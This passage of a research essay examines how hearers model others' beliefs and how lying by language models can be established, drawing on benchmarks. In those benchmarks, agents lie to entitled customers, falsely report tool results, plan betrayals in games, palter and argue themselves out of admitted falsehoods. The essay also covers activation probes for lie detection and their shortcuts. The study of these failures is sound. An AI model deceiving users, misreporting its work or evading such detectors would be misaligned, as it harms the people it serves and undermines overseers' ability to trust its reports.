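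Learned guidance doesn't shrink the individual models, which keep growing with the length of the plan. It helps with searching through possible conversations. A hearer like Jones might need to do that to plan his reply, but not to interpret the conversation he has just had.

The plain search provides more relevant evidence. Dividing its average time by its average number of models gives about four milliseconds per model, on a laptop processor and after the planner had merged equivalent worlds. This figure is rough, and the models came from short puzzles, but it suggests that a hearer who updates one small model after each remark would have plenty of time. In the hardest type of problem, however, the plain search examined about 7,900 models on average and took 42 seconds, which is far too long for a conversation.

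### Do sparse models escape the cost?

One advantage of Bridewell and Isaac's own models is that rules of inference can use the stored beliefs directly. Another is that a contradiction between two beliefs doesn't disable the rest. The size of such a model depends on how many differences of belief the hearer has noticed, not on how many combinations are possible.

Default ascription is cheap as long as the program only has to look for a stored exception, which takes a couple of lookups.

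Checking consistency can take much longer, because some conflicts appear only after further reasoning, as the one over Vicodin did for the physician. If the program uses only simple if-then rules, such as "anyone allergic to acetaminophen is allergic to Vicodin", it can find such conflicts quickly. But if it allows any combination of "and", "or" and "not", deciding whether a set of statements is consistent is NP-complete, so no fast general algorithm is known for that either, even without beliefs about beliefs. Isaac and Bridewell don't specify how FIDE carries out its inferences, so its running time is unknown.

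Sparse models also save space by leaving out uncertainty. In the gossip example, FIDE would make Jones assume, perhaps wrongly, that Bartleby shares his beliefs and therefore knows all twenty facts. Jones could add an entry saying that Bartleby has no opinion about a fact, but FIDE has no entry for "Bartleby may or may not know this". A belief base with the same twenty entries is just as small, but it leaves open whether Bartleby knows the facts.

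The same is true of Pratt's state of mind. Jones can store the belief that Pratt is lying or the belief that he is mistaken, but to consider both he needs two versions of his model of Pratt. If he has the same doubt about ten unrelated remarks, he needs 2^10, or 1,024, versions to cover every combination. Isaac and Bridewell recommend instead that he work with one version and revise it when it stops fitting. This takes very little memory, but in the worst case he has to try every combination before he finds one that fits.

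This trade-off may still be worthwhile in a conversation. People seem to manage with one or two explanations at a time, and a program that considers only the few most likely ones could answer quickly. A program that uses possible worlds could save time in the same way by discarding its least plausible worlds. Either program could then miss the right explanation.

### A benchmark that would settle the question

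The worst-case proofs don't show how long a program would take over an ordinary conversation. Researchers could find out by running at least four programs on the same transcripts: one that lists possible worlds and merges equivalent ones, one that describes them symbolically, as SMCDEL does, one that uses belief bases, and a working version of FIDE that checks its beliefs for consistency.

The transcripts should come from real conversations of different lengths, with two to five speakers. Some should include private asides, people who may have overheard, and statements that contradict earlier ones. After every remark, each program would answer the same questions, such as whether Jones believes that Pratt believes the cronyism story. To keep speed separate from detection, researchers would give all four programs the same information about who heard what and whom each hearer trusts.

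The researchers would record each program's average and slowest response times, because a program that usually answers in a tenth of a second but sometimes takes a minute can't hold a conversation. They would also record each program's memory use and how often the two smaller representations gave different answers from the full possible-worlds model. Where the full model grew too large to build for a whole transcript, they could compare answers on shorter extracts. The transcripts would also show how many events people need to consider after each remark and how fast the models grow in practice, which is the evidence van de Pol and colleagues asked for.

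Bridewell and Isaac would be right if both possible-worlds programs regularly took more than a second or two, while FIDE stayed within that limit and gave nearly the same answers, but wrong if the symbolic program stayed within the limit. If FIDE was fast but often disagreed with the full model, its speed would come from ignoring possibilities, and researchers would have to find out how many lies this made it miss.

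## Can a speaker's real beliefs be established?

Researchers can't count the lies a program misses unless they know which statements were lies, and that depends on what the speakers believed. The logicians' definitions of lying all include the condition B_a ¬p, which means that the speaker a believes p is false. A detector trained on examples needs cases where someone has already determined whether that condition holds. Game records often supply only a substitute, such as AVCORP's labels, which give each player's side but not their beliefs.

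Language models seem easier to study than Pratt. Researchers can ask a model a question when it has no reason to lie and again when it does. They can also ask for a private plan, read the reasoning the model writes before it answers, and sometimes measure its internal activity.

### Checking what the speaker knows

A speaker may say something false out of ignorance. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tries to rule this out with KnownLieBench, a benchmark in which language models work as customer-service agents. In one case, the company owes a customer a refund to her card but would rather keep the money. Before talking to her, the model reads the policy and her record and answers a neutral question about what she is owed. The researchers score the conversation for deception only if the model answers correctly.

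The benchmark has 112 cases in eight domains, from airline refunds to debt collection. In 64 of them, the customer is entitled to what she asks for. In the other 48, a refusal is correct, and these cases test whether the model and the judge can tell a justified refusal from a false one. Eighteen models played the cases under a business incentive without an instruction to lie, and again with one. The table shows how often some of them lied to entitled customers who started out distrustful.

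| Model | Incentive only | Told to lie |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53% | 86% |

On average, the eighteen models lied about 24% of the time with the incentive alone and 69% with the instruction. The customer's initial trust hardly affected how often the models lied, but it affected how often customers caught them. Among the eleven models that lied most under the incentive, distrustful customers detected 72% of those lies and trusting customers 32%. Distrustful customers were more likely to look up the policy, which exposes a false statement without revealing what the agent believes.

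The model's answer to the neutral question is good evidence that, before the conversation, it believed the customer was owed a refund. To conclude that it lied when it told the customer otherwise, we have to assume that it still believed this while following different instructions. The neutral question also covers only whether a refund is owed, so if the model invents a fee or a deadline, the researchers have no earlier answer to compare it with.

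An agent may also give a false report because it couldn't do the task. To separate deception from lack of ability, *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent the relevant facts. If the agent reports a successful download after a tool's output showed that the file doesn't exist, it had the information it needed to report the failure. Each of the 1,532 tasks has a neutral version and a version that adds pressure, a reward, weak oversight or a conflict between goals. The two versions are otherwise the same, so an agent that lacks the ability should fail in both. The table shows the average share of deceptive runs across nine models.

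| Type of task | Neutral version | With an inducement |
|---|---|---|
| Using tools and reporting the results | 10% | 51% |
| Writing and testing code | 10% | 37% |
| Long tasks with changing information | 31% | 87% |

The increases are strong evidence that lack of ability isn't the whole explanation. They are weaker evidence for B_a ¬p, because Xu and colleagues treat a fact as known once the agent has received it. In the long tasks, the evidence arrives over many steps, and some agents may have lost track of it. The language model that judged the runs agreed with human annotators on 97% of a sample of 100. But the annotators judged the same outward behaviour, so their agreement doesn't confirm what the agents believed.

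### Beliefs that change with the prompt

Both benchmarks assume that a model keeps its beliefs when its instructions change. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) give a likely counterexample in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini then said it was Qwen, and they had great difficulty getting it to say otherwise. The effect was much weaker when they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen. They conclude that the first prompt probably changed what the model believed about itself. If so, its false statement was honest, because B_a p held when it spoke.

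Another prompt cast Gemini as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President. Gemini assured him that everything was secure, but it also wrote stage directions for itself, such as snapping to attention. Models given prompts of this kind almost always returned to their usual identity when told to stop role-playing. Gemini may well have believed that its assurance was false (B_a ¬p), but an actor who speaks a false line isn't trying to mislead anyone.

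A model that contradicts its earlier answer may be lying, have changed its mind or be playing a part. The last explanation is especially plausible in the instructed half of KnownLieBench, where the prompt assigns the model a deceptive role. The incentive-only half is better evidence of lying, because nobody asked the model to say anything false.

Smith and colleagues treat a system as believing something to the extent that assuming the belief lets us predict its behaviour. Predicting an action also requires knowing what the system wants. We can usually guess that an animal wants food or safety and work out its beliefs from what it does. A language model's beliefs and goals are both uncertain, so several combinations of them may explain the same answer.

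### Comparing plans with announcements

The reviewers who checked CICERO's Diplomacy games couldn't tell planned betrayals from later changes of mind.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, separated planned deception from changes of mind by recording each agent's private plan, then its public announcement, then its action. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds. In one game, the Diner's Dilemma, the agents split a restaurant bill equally, so each has a reason to order the expensive meal. An agent that announces the cheap meal and then orders the expensive one planned its deception if its private plan was to order the expensive meal, and changed its mind if its plan was to order the cheap one.

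How often agents acted against their announcements depended heavily on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 never did so in Weakest Link, where everyone's reward depends on the player who makes the least effort, but did so 61.9% of the time in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where everyone loses unless one player makes a sacrifice. Llama 4 Maverick ranged from 10.2% to 98.6%. In Shi and colleagues' results, the 0% and 98.6% rates come from different models, although they attribute the full range to "the same model".

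In the games with the most broken announcements, the private plan already contained more than 90% of the deviations. This is evidence that the speaker believed those announcements were false (B_a ¬p) when it made them. GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma was the exception, with only 4.5% of its deviations planned. Most of its broken announcements apparently matched its intentions when it made them, so they weren't lies. An observer who compared only words and actions would have wrongly labelled nearly all of them as lies.

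The models also wrote the plans on request, and Shi and colleagues accept that the plans may not reflect how the models reached their decisions. The program showed each agent its own plan again before the agent announced and before it acted, which would encourage the agent to follow the plan.

Even a planned falsehood may have no obvious motive or victim. In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama agents said they would order the expensive meal but ordered the cheap one, which left the whole group better off. GPT-5.2 agents in the same game gave one another the lowest trust scores throughout, so their false announcements can't have misled many listeners.

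A false belief can also come from the researchers. Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, falsely told agents in a resource game that using green energy would restore the environment. They found deception about planned attacks even among agents that had no permission to lie. But an agent that repeated the green energy claim would only be mistaken, since it would believe the claim (B_a p).

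### Agents that argue themselves out of a lie

Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026), in *Trilemma*, gave agents a reason to hide the truth without asking them to lie. The agents represent employees in a simulated workplace chat. Two employees, Alice and Carol, have privately told friends that they won't work with Bob because he has harassed them. One of them has to join him on a task. Their agents read these messages, have been told to keep private matters private, and are repeatedly asked why they want the other task. They can mislead their colleagues, reveal the secret, refuse to explain or give way.

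Of 140 agents running on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, 135 tried to keep their employee away from Bob.

| What the agent did | Agents | Evidence about its beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Made a false claim after admitting in its reasoning that it was false | 20 | It believed ¬p at some point |
| Made a false claim without admitting this | 21 | It had read the fact that contradicts p |
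| Misdirected without a false claim | 66 | It believed what it said, but this wasn't its real reason |
| Did neither | 28 | No sign of deception |

Misdirection was more common than false claims. An agent might say truthfully that the other task would help Alice learn, and let her colleagues assume that this was why it wanted the task. This is paltering, and B_a ¬p (the agent believes that p is false) does not hold for the literal statement. A detector that looked for statements the speaker disbelieves would miss 66 of the 107 deceptive agents, even if it could read beliefs perfectly.

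The twenty agents that admitted a falsehood are the clearest cases of B_a ¬p, but eighteen of them argued their doubts away before sending the message, and twelve of those ended up treating the claim as true. Carol's agent first reasoned that calling her strong for the task would contradict the evidence, but later decided that doing so was "not a lie".

If we take this reasoning at face value, the twelve agents held B_a ¬p while thinking and B_a p when they spoke, so their final statements were truthful by van Ditmarsch's definition. We could widen the definition to include beliefs that a speaker has recently talked himself out of, but we would have to decide how recently. Written reasoning may also misrepresent what led a model to its answer, so Taraz and colleagues call these statements false claims without saying they are lies.

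Telling the agents never to lie barely changed how many made false claims, but false claims without any admission rose from 9 to 16 in a group of 100 agents. Though small, the effect suggests that an instruction to be honest can remove the evidence of a lie without preventing the false claim.

Taraz and colleagues could not read the reasoning of the closed models they tested, so they couldn't check whether GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5 had noticed that its claims were false. A further experiment got around this by comparing the agents' actions. In it, a colleague called George asks Alice for help at 4 p.m., the only time Bob can hold his first meeting. In eight runs out of ten, Alice's GPT-5.6 Sol agent presented George's slot as fixed and used it to avoid Bob. When Alice had no reason to avoid Bob, her agent usually asked George to change the time. The comparison suggests that the agents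 knew the slot was movable.

### Reading a model's internal activations

A language model processes text as long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input and scores how likely it is that the model is lying, usually by computing a weighted sum. Because a probe doesn't rely on what the model writes, it might detect a lie that can't be detected from the conversation alone.

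In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested lie-detection probes at the UK's AI Security Institute. They found an error in the code that set the threshold for one earlier probe, which had reportedly caught at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of honest answers. When they corrected the error, the share of lies caught fell to 73.2%.

Researchers compared models prompted to lie with models trained to lie. One trained model assumes that the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. When it translates the user's words into French, it uses feminine endings. These endings are better evidence of a hidden belief than a confession would be, because the model acts on the belief without being asked about it.

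Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers recognized as honest, so guessing scores 0.5. The earlier probe scored 0.85 on prompted lies but 0.52 on trained ones. A new probe, which reads the model's activations as it answers the question "did you lie?", scored 0.81 on prompted lies and 0.65 on trained ones. A language model that read the liars' written reasoning scored 0.82. It had an advantage, because Cooney and colleagues had kept only lies where the reasoning revealed the belief.

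Low lie-detection scores on older models trained to lie are harder to interpret. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of such models and found little evidence that they held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. A model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may have learned to say it automatically. In either case, a probe that doesn't flag the sentence as a lie could be right.

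Even a high score may not show that a probe detects lying. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe that was trained on lies about geography and then perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history, but the probe may have learned to recognise the prompt template. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) cites earlier work in which probes confused lying with negation, treating "the sky is not blue" like "the sky is green".

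von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for such shortcuts systematically. They had models answer factual questions as ordinary assistants and as characters such as a flat-earther. They then placed the true and false answers after the same character prompt, so that a probe couldn't use the prompt to tell them apart. Another test asked for an answer in square brackets and offered a correct answer in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. A probe that tracks obedience would prefer the wrong answer.

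The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B. Each score is the chance that a probe ranks a true answer as more truthful than a false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 0 means the probe always gets the order wrong.

| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Bracket test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
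| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The last row shows von Klinski and colleagues' probe. They trained it on cases where the obedient answer was false, so its success on the bracket test is unsurprising, but its score with the character prompts is progress. The probe detects departures from what they call the model's default belief, which is what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. A model playing a flat-earther is lying by that standard, whether or not it internally represents the character's words as false at the time.

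The hardest case for a probe is a lie worded exactly like an honest statement. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) studied models that say "I do not know the answer" to dangerous questions, sometimes truthfully and sometimes not. In one model's data, nearly all the lies were denials of knowledge, so a program that only checked whether a reply denied knowledge would rank lies above honest answers 92% of the time.

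Al Zami and colleagues therefore built a probe from the difference between two averages:

d = (average activations when the model knows the answer) − (average activations when nobody could know it).

The same denial followed every question, so its wording couldn't separate the two groups. A new reply scores highly if its activations point in the direction d. This score separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two models, narrowly on a third, and not on a fourth.

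Of these probes, this one comes closest to measuring B_a ¬p, where p is "I don't know the answer". But it detects only signs of knowledge, and the speaker lies only by denying that knowledge. The known and unknowable questions also differed in subject and form, so the probe may partly detect the type of question, though a probe built from more closely matched questions passed all the tests set in advance.

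Other methods also helped in some settings. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) reports that probes transfer better between datasets when they are based on how a model's activations change as it plays honest and deceptive characters. Al Zami and colleagues extended that approach. Their version worked well on three of four models, but for denials of knowledge it mostly tracked the wording. When they allowed false alarms on only 1% of honest answers, none of the six detectors they compared caught half the lies on any model.

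KnownLieBench also looked inside two models and found that a signal for "yes, the customer is entitled" was weaker just before a deceptive answer than just before an honest one. The paper warns that the signal isn't a direct measure of belief and may only reflect the "no" that the model was about to write.

### People and closed systems

Jones can't use most of these methods on Pratt, and a program dealing with another company's agent can't use many of them either.

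| Evidence | Open model | Closed model | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | Yes, in a fresh conversation | Yes, in a fresh conversation | Yes, but he will remember it |
| Private plan | Yes | Only if whoever runs it can ask | Rarely |
| Written reasoning | Yes | Usually hidden | No |
| Activations | Yes | Only for the developer | No |
| Actions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Neutral questions may reveal more about people's beliefs than about language models' because, according to Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, models' beliefs depend much more on context. If Pratt remarked last week, when he had nothing to gain, that Smith deserved a promotion, Jones has some reason to think Pratt still believes it. But Pratt may have been flattering Smith then and speaking honestly now.

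Inferring beliefs from actions carries over best to Pratt's case. The model that used feminine endings revealed a belief it denied holding, and Pratt may do the same. If he calls Smith a flatterer with no ability but keeps giving him the most difficult clients, he probably thinks Smith is good at the job. Jones still has to rule out other explanations, such as Pratt wanting Smith to fail.

### Testing speakers whose beliefs are known

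An experiment could settle much of this question by controlling what speakers learn. Researchers would show each speaker a document about an unfamiliar event, then offer a reward for persuading a hearer of some claim p. Some speakers would see accurate evidence against p, some would see misleading evidence for it, and some would see nothing relevant. If they all said p, the first group would be lying, the second mistaken and the third bluffing. A fourth group would have to mislead the hearer using only true statements. Both people and language models could take part.

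The researchers would check each speaker's belief with neutral questions before and after the conversation, and with a private bet on whether p was true. If the speaker was a language model, they could also check its written reasoning, but they shouldn't use the same evidence to label the lies and to detect them. They would train detectors on some topics and speakers and test them on others, using lies and honest statements with identical wording.

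A detector that separated the groups under these conditions, with few false alarms, would be responding to belief or to something closely tied to it. If it succeeded only when the wording or the instructions differed, it would be relying on those differences instead. The checks on belief might also give conflicting results, as they could for the agents that argued themselves into a claim. If that happened often, there would be no clear answer to whether B_a ¬p holds for those speakers, and no detector could recover one.

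Even this experiment would leave out some lies. As Cooney and colleagues point out, showing that a speaker holds a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can include only lies they can already expose in some way. If a speaker hid a belief in every answer, plan and bet, the test would label him honest and count it as an error when a detector caught him.
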